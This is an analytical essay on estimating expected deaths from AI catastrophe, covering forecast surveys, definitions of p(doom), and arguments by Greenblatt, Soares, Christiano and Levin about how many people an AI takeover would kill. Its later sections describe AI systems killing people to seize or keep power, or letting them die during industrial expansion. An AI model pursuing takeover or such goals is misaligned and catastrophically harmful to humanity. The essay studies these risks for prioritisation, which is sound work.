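Nobody knows the year of a future catastrophe, so the formula for lives saved needs an average cohort share:

average S = sum over years of (chance that the catastrophe comes in that year, if it comes at all × S for that year)

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are a starting point for estimating when a catastrophe might strike. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees when AGI would have an even chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy. Among the 59 people who agreed to publication, the median answer was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. If the catastrophe came in 2033, 94% of the people alive in 2025 would still be alive. If it came five years after AGI, in 2038, 90% would be.

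This group probably leans towards early dates, since people who expect AGI to take a long time have less reason to work on its risks. The spread of its answers also understates each person's uncertainty, because someone who gives an even chance of AGI by 2033 thinks it could just as easily come later. In January 2026 Lifland gave a range of 2028 to 2165 for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

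A fuller version of the fast forecast must include some late dates. The median respondent put a 25% chance on AGI by 2030, so a rough version gives equal chances to catastrophes in 2029, 2032, 2038 and 2055. The first two dates follow the survey, and the last two are assumptions about the half of the probability it doesn't cover. On average, 88% of today's people would still be alive when the catastrophe strikes, down from 94%, mostly because of the 2055 date.

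A slower forecast can be drawn from an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They were asked when AI would have an even chance of being able to do all human work, and the middle half of their answers ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The survey predates almost three years of rapid progress, and automating all work is a more demanding standard than automating 90% of roles. The answers are still a reasonable basis for a slow case, in which a catastrophe is equally likely in 2035, 2055, 2075 and 2095.

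| Assumed dates | Average share of lives | Average share of life-years | Lifland's $375 per life becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 only | 94% | 84% | $400 |
| Fast, with some late dates | 88% | 74% | $425 |
| Slow | 59% | 38% | $640 |
| Same risk every year for a century | 48% | 31% | $780 |

The last column still assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. Correcting for people who die before it strikes makes little difference if nearly all the risk falls within the next ten or fifteen years, but roughly doubles the cost per life if the risk is spread evenly over the century that Ord's 10% covers. In that case, the average cohort share is 48%, which is the average of 48 years that today's people have left divided by 100 years.

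Each arrival date should be weighted by how dangerous AI would be if it arrived then, and that danger may differ between dates. In the February survey, people who expected AGI sooner showed a weak tendency to see a higher risk. If AI that arrives early is twice as dangerous as AI that arrives late, the two early dates in the fast case should get twice the weight, which raises the average cohort share from 88% to 91%.

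On Lifland's figures, the date alone could make bed nets a better choice than reducing AI risk only if the catastrophe came after about 2110, when fewer than 8% of today's people would still be alive. Animal welfare, at $450 per equivalent human life, comes much closer and would equal AI risk reduction if the catastrophe came in 2045. But a donor who counts only humans alive today should apply the same rule to chickens. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so nearly all the birds that a welfare campaign helps have not hatched when the donor gives. Excluding them removes almost all of the animal welfare estimate. The bed net estimate falls far less, because charities usually distribute nets within a year or two and most of the children the nets protect have already been born.

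## Splitting a headline risk figure into kinds of outcome

Lifland's 10% covers futures in which everyone dies and futures in which nobody does, so we can't infer from it what share of people would die. Many published probabilities of AI "doom", which insiders call p(doom), have the same problem. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, brought these figures to a mass audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the panic that followed, as people discovered that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–25%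 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Suppose two people both put p(doom) at 20%. One means extinction, which gives 1.6 billion expected deaths with 8 billion people alive. The other means that AI systems will run the world while people go on living in it, so the expected number of deaths is zero. We need to know which outcome a p(doom) figure refers to before we can convert it into expected deaths.

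### Where the definitions draw the line

Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is broader than extinction and that his estimate covers the period up to 2120. The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament distinguished catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, from extinction, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

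*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, used the term "existential catastrophe" much more narrowly than Ord did. It limited the term to extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that for at least a million years either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. An AI takeover that kept a billion people alive in a booming economy could therefore count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition but not under the study's.

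Other definitions have much lower thresholds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030, but an outcome could qualify through a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or other harms. Shulman and Thornley, by contrast, count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people.

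Legislators have set even lower thresholds. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 and before later amendments, used a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured. Under either law's threshold, an event can qualify without killing anyone.

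### What surveys and forecasts reveal about the split

The February 2026 survey of summit attendees asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The 59 published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent attributed most of their probability to the indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

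Nobody asked the respondents to divide their totals by kind of outcome, but some of their comments help with doing so. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Respondents also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One excluded any future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. That definition leaves open what had happened to those humans, which a donor counting present lives would want to know.

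One commenter objected that the survey's organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook, which covered perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk, and had then recommended memos promoting some of the priorities the survey asked about. An organiser agreed that the group was selected but thought that many attendees had answered before reading the memos. Another critic said a representative survey would include several schools of thought, among them academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. People also tend to join such a community because they already think the risk is high, so the 25% probably overstates what AI researchers in general believe. It is less clear whether the selection raised or lowered the share of deaths relative to disempowerment.

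The 2022 tournament provides better evidence on the split, because the same forecasters answered both questions. About 88 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 30 AI experts gave figures for AI, and the table shows their medians.

| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
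| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts | Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 6% | 22% | 25% |

Extinction also kills more than a tenth of humanity, so dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of the share of catastrophe risk that is extinction risk. The ratio of two medians may differ from the ratio a typical forecaster has in mind. Still, both groups seem to have expected most AI catastrophes of this size to leave survivors, most strongly for the near future. This matters when counting only present lives, because early catastrophes are the ones most people alive today would live to see.

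Some forecasters argued that killing everyone would be difficult, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little incentive to make the great effort of reaching them. Others answered that AI systems might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of their own projects, for instance by cooling it, and that living somewhere remote would then be no protection.

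The organisers also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. The 16 superforecasters who did best put catastrophe by 2100 at 1.82% and extinction at 0.088%, so extinction made up about 5% of the catastrophe risk. Nobody knows whether this skill carries over to forecasting events decades away. By contrast, an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Hadshar lists for comparison, gave 5% for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and 5% for extinction, which leaves almost no probability for a catastrophe with survivors. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, left the forecasts of both sides of the tournament roughly unchanged.

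Rosenberg and colleagues then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for two months in 2023. By the end, the median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, in the study's narrow sense, was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. The median chances of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period were 32% and 1%. The narrow existential risk was nearly two-thirds as large as the risk of mass death for the worried group, but only about an eighth as large for the sceptics. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely also seem to expect it to be deadlier, so the total risk and its split between outcomes should come from the same people.

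The study's definition may have left out much of the risk. One reader estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from AI takeover, because they expected the economy to boom and whoever held power to keep some humans alive. The researchers replied that they had wanted to stay closer to Ord's wording but could not turn "destruction of humanity's long-term potential" into a question with a checkable answer. That difficulty helps explain why there are so few forecasts of disempowerment. The gap between the groups narrowed when the researchers asked about a wider set of harms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30% to a list that included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being over the next thousand years.

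In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked experts about the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The panel was different from the one in 2022, so the small drop from 12% is weak evidence that opinion has changed. The new figures also cover everything from a tenth of humanity dying to everyone dying, so they don't change the tournament's split between extinction and catastrophes short of extinction.

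### Estimates from historical comparisons

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses reference classes rather than people's hunches. Reference classes are sets of past events that superhuman AI might resemble, and Freitas-Groff measured how often those events ended badly. One class was the arrival of a much more intelligent species, measured partly by the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached them. Other classes included threatening inventions, known extinction threats such as asteroids, and the power of governments and corporations over individuals.

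Freitas-Groff's average estimates for human extinction by 2070 run from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combined the classes. His averages for AI control of the resources humans now hold run from about 16% to 26%. His main finding is the gap between the two ranges, and he places existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, somewhere in between.

This supports the idea that AI could gain great power without killing everyone, but it does not measure the probability of disempowerment. Some of the resource figures are shares rather than probabilities. Governments and corporations control a large share of what people own, but people have not lost control of their future as a result. As Freitas-Groff recognises, AI control of resources could even increase humanity's potential. The extinction estimates are also weak because no invention has yet wiped out humanity, so the rate for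 threatening inventions depends heavily on his starting assumption.

### Whether disempowerment is doom

In a December 2025 poll on an online forum for effective altruists, readers chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The options ranged from mass suffering and extinction to futures in which humans keep control but inequality grows. AI killing a tenth of humanity and a bloodless takeover after which human welfare rises rapidly fell in between. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not consider disempowerment to be doom. Twelve people estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life if AGI arrives, with a median of 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass deaths was also 15%, from at most twelve answers.

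These samples are far too small to represent anyone else, but the poll author's own estimates illustrate the problem. He gave 15% to a catastrophe with mass deaths and 60% to disempowerment without them, so his p(doom) is 15% or 75%, depending on whether it includes disempowerment. His expected death toll is the same either way.

One respondent argued that no outcome between extinction and human control would last, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead. If so, most of the probability assigned to disempowerment belongs under extinction. The poll's author replied that humans tolerate many species that are slightly in their way, and that a trace of the same consideration from AI systems may be enough for people to survive. A forecaster has to judge which argument is more plausible before splitting a total risk figure.

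### Dividing a total into five classes

The first step is to check which causes the headline figure covers, up to what date, and on what condition. The condition can make a large difference. Among superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament, the median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, but the median chance of extinction assuming AGI arrives by 2070 was 1%.

The next step is to set up outcome classes that do not overlap. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Some scenarios fit more than one category, so each goes in the first one it fits. The same rule works for classes based on what happens to people, provided the tests come in a fixed order.

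Ines, an imaginary forecaster, gives a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The table shows her illustrative probabilities, with the tests applied from top to bottom.

| Outcome class | Test | Ines's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies | 2.5% |
| Takeover with partial die-off | Humans permanently lose control and at least 1% of them die | 3% |
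| Disempowerment without killing | Humans permanently lose control and fewer than 1% of them die | 4.5% |
| Great-power war | Competition over AI leads to a war between major powers | 2% |
| Mass-casualty attack | People or AI systems carry out an attack that kills thousands or more | 5% |

Ines gets the first three figures from two estimates. If AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, she thinks there is a one in four chance that everyone dies, which accounts for 2.5 points of her 10%. If there are survivors, she thinks there is a two in five chance that at least 1% of people died. That splits the remaining 7.5 points into 3 for outcomes where at least 1% died and 4.5 for outcomes where fewer did.

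Ines's 10% doesn't include the last two classes, because humanity can survive a terrible war or attack and still control its future. She has to add them, which raises her total to 17%. The table lists war before attack so that an attack that starts a great-power war counts as part of the war. The 1% line between the two kinds of disempowerment is arbitrary, but she must set it before she assigns probabilities.

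Two of Critch and Tsimerman's stories show how the tests work. In one, nobody intends harm, but robots take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining humans starve. If some people survived, this would count as a takeover with partial die-off, even though AI systems gained power gradually and partly through elections. In the other, a robotics company fighting its own government releases a pathogen that kills most of humanity. This counts as a mass-casualty attack because major powers are not at war and AI systems have not taken over. Deaths in that class can range from thousands to billions.

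The five classes do not cover every outcome. In 2026 the institute asked forecasters what might cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and they most often pointed to cyberattacks and to errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An accidental power-grid failure that kills 10,000 people is not an attack, and a dictator who uses AI to seize permanent power has not handed control to AI. If a headline figure includes such cases, the breakdown needs a sixth class for all other outcomes, or these cases will inflate the other five.

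Wars are particularly hard to attribute. In the institute's 2026 survey, some experts thought AI was so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated other dangers as separate from AI. The first group might count a nuclear war over Taiwan's chip factories as an AI catastrophe, and the second might not. A donor who also has an estimate for nuclear war should count each war in only one of the two estimates.

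Splitting her original 10% lets Ines narrow the range of expected deaths before she estimates how many people a takeover would kill. With 8 billion people alive, her 2.5% for extinction comes to 200 million expected deaths. Her 3% for a takeover with partial die-off adds at most 240 million, and disempowerment adds almost nothing. The total is between 200 million and 440 million, whereas Lifland's method would give 800 million.

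She can also check her figures against her other beliefs. If she had said elsewhere that AI has a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity, she would have contradicted herself, since she gives extinction alone a 2.5% chance.

### Common mistakes

Suppose someone asks Ines how likely it is that AI will be used in an attack that kills thousands, and she says 7%. This includes 2 percentage points for cases in which AI systems release a pathogen to weaken humanity and then take over. Those 2 points are already in the first two rows of her table. If she entered 7% in the last row, she would raise her total from 17% to 19% and count the pathogen's victims twice, as deaths in a takeover and as deaths in an attack.

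Treating a forecast's threshold as the death toll can distort an estimate of expected deaths. The tournament's experts gave a 12% chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity. Multiplying 12% by 10% of 8 billion gives 96 million expected deaths, which assumes that every such catastrophe stops just past the threshold. But the same experts gave extinction a 3% chance, which alone accounts for 240 million expected deaths. If the catastrophes in the other 9 percentage points each killed only a tenth of humanity, the total would be 312 million, and if they killed nearly everyone, it would approach 960 million. The error can be much larger when the threshold is low. Someone who mistook the 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage for a chance of extinction would get 5 billion expected deaths, while someone who assumed that each event killed exactly 50 people would get 31.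 Neither number is meaningful, because some of these events would only destroy property.

Subtracting one group's extinction estimate from another group's estimate for a broader outcome is unreliable because the groups may disagree about extinction. Taking the tournament experts' 3% for extinction from the summit attendees' 25% for extinction or disempowerment leaves 22%, but the attendees may have put extinction far above 3%, and their question was not limited to AI. Taking the experts' 3% from the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe gives catastrophes with survivors an impossible probability of −0.87%.

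Subtracting one median from another can mislead even within one group. Suppose three people give totals of 5%, 10% and 60%, of which extinction makes up 1, 8 and 9 points. The median total is 10% and the median for extinction is 8%, so subtracting gives 2% for everything else. But subtracting for each person gives 4%, 2% and 51%, with a median of 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in 2026, when it compared AI with other causes of catastrophe, by calculating the ratio for each respondent and then taking the median. For experts, that median was 67% if AI progress is rapid.

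## Estimating deaths in an AI takeover

Ines, the imaginary forecaster, gave a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a one in four chance that everyone dies if that happens. She still needs to estimate what share of people would die in a takeover that leaves survivors. No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can measure that share or the chance that everyone dies. The published figures are guesses based on arguments about what goals powerful AI systems would have and what resources they would need to keep people alive.

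Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made one of the most detailed of these guesses. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average and would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His definition of takeover excludes cases where people trade power away and the AI systems mostly keep their side of the deal.

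### Three ways a takeover could kill people

An AI system might kill people to take power, for example by releasing a virus to remove the only opponents able to stop it. It might also kill people afterwards because they still threatened its hold on power. Weaker systems might kill many people in failed takeover attempts. The more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths.

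Killing people can also backfire, because it provokes a response and drives away any human allies the AI has. Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Several readers objected in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that coup leaders want a population to rule and trading partners who will not impose sanctions, while an AI system with enough robots needs neither. Greenblatt replied that a system that gains control gradually has little reason to kill anyone while doing so. He pointed to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which the AI kills people at the end, when doing so hardly affects its chances of success.

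Another reader suggested that an AI could take over by provoking a nuclear war, since people are more vulnerable to one than machines are. Greenblatt thought such a war would probably kill fewer than a quarter of all people, and the reader conceded that his own information was out of date. Overall, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. For both figures, he assumes later events do not kill everyone anyway.

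Greenblatt worries more about what happens afterwards. AI systems in full control might build factories and power plants so quickly that the waste heat boils the oceans, or they might strip the Earth for materials. He thinks this would kill everyone unless the systems had some motive to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive and an 80% chance that a small motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that people survive the expansion.

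He then gives perhaps a 30% chance that AI systems would care enough about keeping people alive to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it, which lowers the 20% to about 15%. They might also have no interest in rapid expansion. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction. His average toll is about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that, other cases with very high tolls for 7, and cases with lower tolls for about another 7.

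Finally, AI systems might want people dead. Humans feature so heavily in training that a system could develop strong preferences about them, and some of those preferences might be hostile. A system might also harm people to carry out a threat. Greenblatt thinks a system that reflected on its goals would probably come to care about something less specific than the fate of the people alive at the time. He estimates an 8% chance that this cause would kill many people and a 4% chance that it would kill everyone.

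| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AI systems that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| All three together | 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The average tolls cannot simply be added up, because nobody dies twice. Greenblatt instead takes the 25% chance of extinction and assumes that 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases:

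0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He does not show where the 35% comes from, but his other figures roughly reproduce it. If we set aside cases of extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover itself about 21% and hostile motives about 3%. If these causes are independent, 64% of people survive all three and 36% die. The same method gives a 22% chance of extinction, slightly below his 25%.

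In an earlier discussion, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and he later cut that to 20%. After publishing the notes, he became more pessimistic again, raising the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35% and putting the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. He did not give a new total. If both figures refer to industrial expansion alone, the method above gives an average toll of about 57%.

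### What it would cost an AI to spare people

Greenblatt's 85% depends on an AI system having to give up little to keep people alive. A system with very long-term plans might try to use the matter and energy of other galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, some of those galaxies are always moving out of reach, so the main drawback of protecting people is that the system would start later and reach fewer galaxies. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone into them, and then resume expanding.

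Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay the AI by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach because of the delay. Keeping the Earth habitable would take more, though he thinks still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running the scans on computers might use only a trillionth. Even an AI that cared about people only very slightly could therefore find it worthwhile to keep them alive.

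Such a motive could come from the AI itself, if training left it with slight concern for people. It could also come from others who would offer the AI something in return for sparing humans. Aliens that it met later might do this if they valued living humans. More speculatively, the AI might engage in acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. For instance, humans elsewhere in reality who had kept control of their AI might set aside resources for what a victorious AI wants, predicting that it would spare its makers in return.

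Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60% of his hope to trade with unseen aliens and 40% to the AI's own concern, so a donor who finds such trade far-fetched should be much more pessimistic than Greenblatt is. He put the chance that AI systems would care enough on their own account at 35% in one comment and roughly 50% in another. Replacing his original 85% with 35%, and keeping the 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, gives people a 28% chance of surviving industrial expansion.

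### When a small motive would not be enough

An AI system might care slightly about people and still let them die. Greenblatt gives impatience as one reason. If a system would much rather have its resources now, a month's delay could make it lose more than a millionth of everything it values, and a tiny concern for people would not outweigh that loss. He adds that impatient systems are less likely to attempt a takeover, because much of what they would gain would lose its value before they could collect it, and more likely to accept a deal with humans.

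Competition is another reason an AI system might not protect people. If several systems are racing to build industry and cannot agree to slow down, one that pauses to build shelters may lose a large part of its share of resources to the others, far more than a billionth.

An AI system might also never get around to keeping humans alive. Greenblatt observes that companies and governments almost never do a good job on tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work. He thinks AI systems running a vast industrial expansion might do better, but he doesn't rule out the same neglect.

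One critic thought that Greenblatt had the default backwards. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of what an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. The critic argued that an AI that valued humanity slightly, but valued another galaxy more, would likewise take the galaxy every time.

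Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of concern that people often show. Even people who try to maximise the good they do would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. Another critic answered that this reflects a human insensitivity to large numbers, which a superintelligent system would be unlikely to share. This disagreement matters more than the size of the delay. An AI system that sets aside a small share of its resources for mercy can spare people with almost no loss to its other goals. But if it compares sparing people with the best alternative use of the same resources, it will choose the alternative, even though keeping people alive would take few resources.

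### What Greenblatt counts as death

Two of Greenblatt's definitions make his estimate harder to use when counting only present lives. First, he counts some people as dead whose bodies are still alive. These are people whom an AI system changes without their informed consent, if the change makes them extremely different people or is one they would consider as bad as death. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they approve of it. Second, he counts people as dead if they are scanned into computers against their will, unless they would accept it on reflection.

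A donor comparing AI work with bed nets may not want to count someone whose brain has been rewired as dead, however terrible the change. Greenblatt thinks such outcomes are unlikely and says that counting forced uploads as deaths barely changes his numbers. The two definitions of death therefore probably produce similar totals, though he gives no separate figures to confirm this.

Greenblatt's definition of extinction is a bigger problem. It requires the takeover to result in every human being dead within 300 years, by which time everyone alive today would have died anyway. If an AI system let people live out their lives but prevented them from having children, humanity would be extinct within about 120 years, and nobody alive at the takeover would have died early. The definition would count this as extinction, so his sum would treat it as killing everyone.

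Most of the deaths Greenblatt describes would come much sooner than that, so the correction is probably small. If a fifth of his extinction cases were slow ones in which nobody died early, the average toll would fall from 51% to 46%. His earlier estimate doesn't need this correction because it excluded cases in which AI systems let everyone live a normal lifespan. All of these tolls apply only to people still alive at the takeover, so a presentist also has to multiply them by the cohort share.

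### The argument that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think Greenblatt is far too optimistic. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) summarises their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that the current path to superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

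Soares had given the reasons at more length in his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, which considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. Such a system could burn plants and animals for energy. It might also surround the sun with equipment to capture its light, which would freeze the Earth. Soares argued that an indifferent system has no reason to leave the Earth alone, even if it could take what it needed from the rest of the universe, because it can take both.

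Soares also thinks people would remain a threat, because a civilisation that has just built one superintelligence might build another. Killing everyone, he argues, would be easier than watching them all forever. One participant in the discussion disputed this, because even several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use almost none of the available resources. Soares's point is therefore more convincing for a system that has only just won than for one that has been in control for years.

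Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the chance is more like 50% than 99%. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on things such as treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they do not believe in. Because the gain is so small, Christiano argued, even a slight preference for or against human survival would determine whether an AI killed everyone, and Soares had not shown that AI systems would have no such preference.

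Christiano also thought there were more likely reasons for an AI to kill people than indifference. He was more worried that AI systems at war with one another would seize people's resources to win, because a few days' advantage can decide a war even when it adds nothing to total resources. Weak systems might kill people because they had no safer way to control them. Others might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre.

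Soares conceded part of this. His essay was meant only to explain why an indifferent AI would kill people, not to prove that AI systems would be indifferent. He thinks they would be, because making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully safe. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to replace people with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing everyone. Humans who set out to preserve nature might similarly redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

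Soares and Christiano also disagreed about war between AI systems. Soares expects a single system to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he does not expect long fights over resources. Christiano considered such fights the most likely cause of human deaths, but their absence does not lower Soares's estimate, because he thinks the winner would kill everyone anyway. Elsewhere Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of one that kills most people, which implies that about half of takeovers would do so. He warned readers to treat these figures as having half a significant figure.

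A commenter on Redwood Research's version of Greenblatt's notes agreed with much of the reasoning but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care about people even a little. He assigned about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. His reason for the low training estimate was similar to Soares's. He thought developers who could make an AI care about actual people, rather than a crude imitation of them, would probably also have prevented the takeover.

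Most of the difference between Greenblatt's and Yudkowsky's estimates comes from the chance that the AI would choose to spare people. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 15% and change nothing else, the chance that people survive industrial expansion is only 12%. The evidence for either number is weak. Training on human writing could plausibly leave an AI with some concern for people, but nobody knows whether that concern would survive in a system powerful enough to take over. We don't know enough about the motives of future AI systems to justify near-certainty that everyone would die, or to justify an estimate that relies on an 85% chance of mercy.

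### Levin's two peaks

John Clark Levin, who published a reply to Greenblatt in 2026, expects superintelligent AI to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone.

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or a tiny number survive as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |

Levin says that this amounts to expected deaths of around 89% if there is a takeover, but he does not show the calculation. Assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the middle row reproduces his figure. The first two rows then contribute 29 and 4 percentage points of expected deaths, or 33 in total. Dividing by their combined probability gives 0.33 ÷ 0.37, or 89%.

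On this reading, the 89% is right only if the first two rows include every takeover and none of the 63% involves one. Greenblatt's definition is broader, because it includes cases where AI systems seize all power without killing many people. If such cases made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, Levin's expected death toll from a takeover would be 0.33 ÷ 0.47, or 70%. If they made up 29 points, it would be 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore disagree much less about deaths than the gap between 50% and 89% suggests.

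They do disagree about partial die-offs. Levin finds it hard to imagine an AI that cares enough about people to avoid killing them in the takeover but lets billions die as a by-product of its factories. He argues first that people would fight desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and that either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat.

This is a good objection to scenarios in which an industrial disaster unfolds slowly and people can still oppose it, but it is weaker against Greenblatt's version, in which the AI systems hold effectively all power before the expansion begins. A system that strong could defeat a rebellion without killing everyone, and it might gain little by continuing to kill after the rebels had lost. Greenblatt similarly asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%.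 If it would not, a system with even a slight reason to spare people would stop early.

Levin also argues that societies limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. When a pandemic overwhelms hospitals, the death rate can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but massacres may follow once the army is defeated. Levin expects the same pattern with a hostile superintelligence, which would face either working defences or none.

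His examples show that tolls can rise abruptly, but not that they keep rising until nearly everyone is dead. A tenfold increase in a death rate of 1% still leaves 90% of people alive, and most pandemics and massacres leave survivors. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* considers a catastrophe that kills half the world's people but leaves infrastructure and climate intact. It concludes that extinction within about a generation would be "exceedingly unlikely", because several billion people could survive at first on existing supplies even if food, water and power systems failed. That analysis doesn't include a hostile AI or a ruined climate, but it suggests that losing the systems Levin lists would not be enough to kill everyone, so a near-total toll would require an AI that kept killing or made the planet uninhabitable.

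Levin's third argument is that only a narrow range of conditions would produce an intermediate death toll. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, he says, roughly half kill everyone on board and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50%, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half the passengers. He expects that a superintelligence would similarly either be safe enough to do little harm or have many times the power needed to kill everyone, just as nuclear arsenals grew within decades from a single bomb that could destroy one city to enough bombs for tens of thousands of cities.

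The comparison with airliners is weaker than it looks, because passengers on a plane all crash together, while eight billion people live in very different places and would face different dangers. Being able to kill everyone also does not give a system a reason to do so. The nuclear example is evidence against his argument, because countries that could destroy tens of thousands of city centres have not done so.

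Participants in another forum discussion listed several ways AI could kill a billion people without causing extinction. AI systems might start a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, kill part of the population that they considered a threat, or badly damage the environment while racing one another. One participant guessed that such events would typically kill around a billion people. A war that killed the same fraction of humanity as the Second World War would kill about 300 million today.

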